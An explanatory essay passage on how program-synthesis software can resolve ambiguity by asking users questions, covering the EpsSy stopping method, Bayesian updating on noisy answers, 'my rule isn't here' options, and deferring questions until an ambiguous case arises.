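Ji and colleagues developed a second method, EpsSy, that asks fewer questions but accepts a small risk of error. It stops when nearly all the programs in its sample behave alike, or when the program it ranks as most likely has passed enough questions chosen to reveal whether it is wrong. The random method needed 54.4% more questions than EpsSy to repair programs and 35.0% more to edit text. EpsSy returned the wrong program only 0.60% of the time.

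But EpsSy limits its error rate only on average over the prior. If it allows a 5% error rate, it can adopt a rule that 96% of people want without asking anybody, and the other 4% will all get the wrong rule.

Asking a question can make the result worse if the software always follows the answer. Suppose the prior gives rule A a 95% chance and rule B a 5% chance, and users answer 88.5% of questions correctly, as they did with Socrates. Software that asks once and follows the answer would choose the right rule 88.5% of the time, compared with 95% if it never asked and always chose A. By Bayes' rule, an answer in favor of B should raise B's probability from 5% to 29%. A second answer in favor of B, on a different case, would raise it to 76% if the two answers were equally reliable and their errors were independent. A surprising answer is therefore a good reason to ask again before discarding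 either rule.

### When no answer is right

The user's intended rule may not be among the candidates. Suppose another user wants to keep her own face and her sister's unblurred, but her sister doesn't appear in the photo she edited. None of the four programs in Alice's example does what she wants. The question refers to Person X and Person Y without specifying whether either is her sister. If she imagines that Person X is, she will choose "herself and Person X", and the software will adopt the program that keeps every smiling face. The question has then led to a hidden misgeneralization, because this program fits both her example and her answer and will work until a stranger smiles in one of her photos.

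She needs an option that means "my rule isn't here", because "None of the above" in this question selects the program that keeps the leftmost face. If she chooses the new option, the software must then ask for another example or consider a wider family of rules. Letting people type their own answer can serve the same purpose, since an answer that no candidate predicts shows that the list is incomplete. This is one advantage of labelled cases, although people make more mistakes with them.

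Sometimes the user can't answer because they have no preference yet, like a hiker who has never thought about how deep a boot's lugs should be. If forced to choose, the hiker might give a different answer next week. If the hiker can reply "I don't know", the software can keep both interpretations and show what each would lead to.

The software can also wait to ask until an ambiguous case comes up. To ask a good question, it must already have worked out the condition under which the interpretations differ, such as a name with more than two words. It can therefore run normally on every other name and stop at the first one that meets the condition. The user then judges a real case, whose consequences are easier to see than those of an imagined one, and never has to answer if no such name turns up. This doesn't work for ambiguities the software hasn't found, and someone has to be available when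 the case arrives. A payment system that runs overnight, for example, might have to hold a payment until morning.
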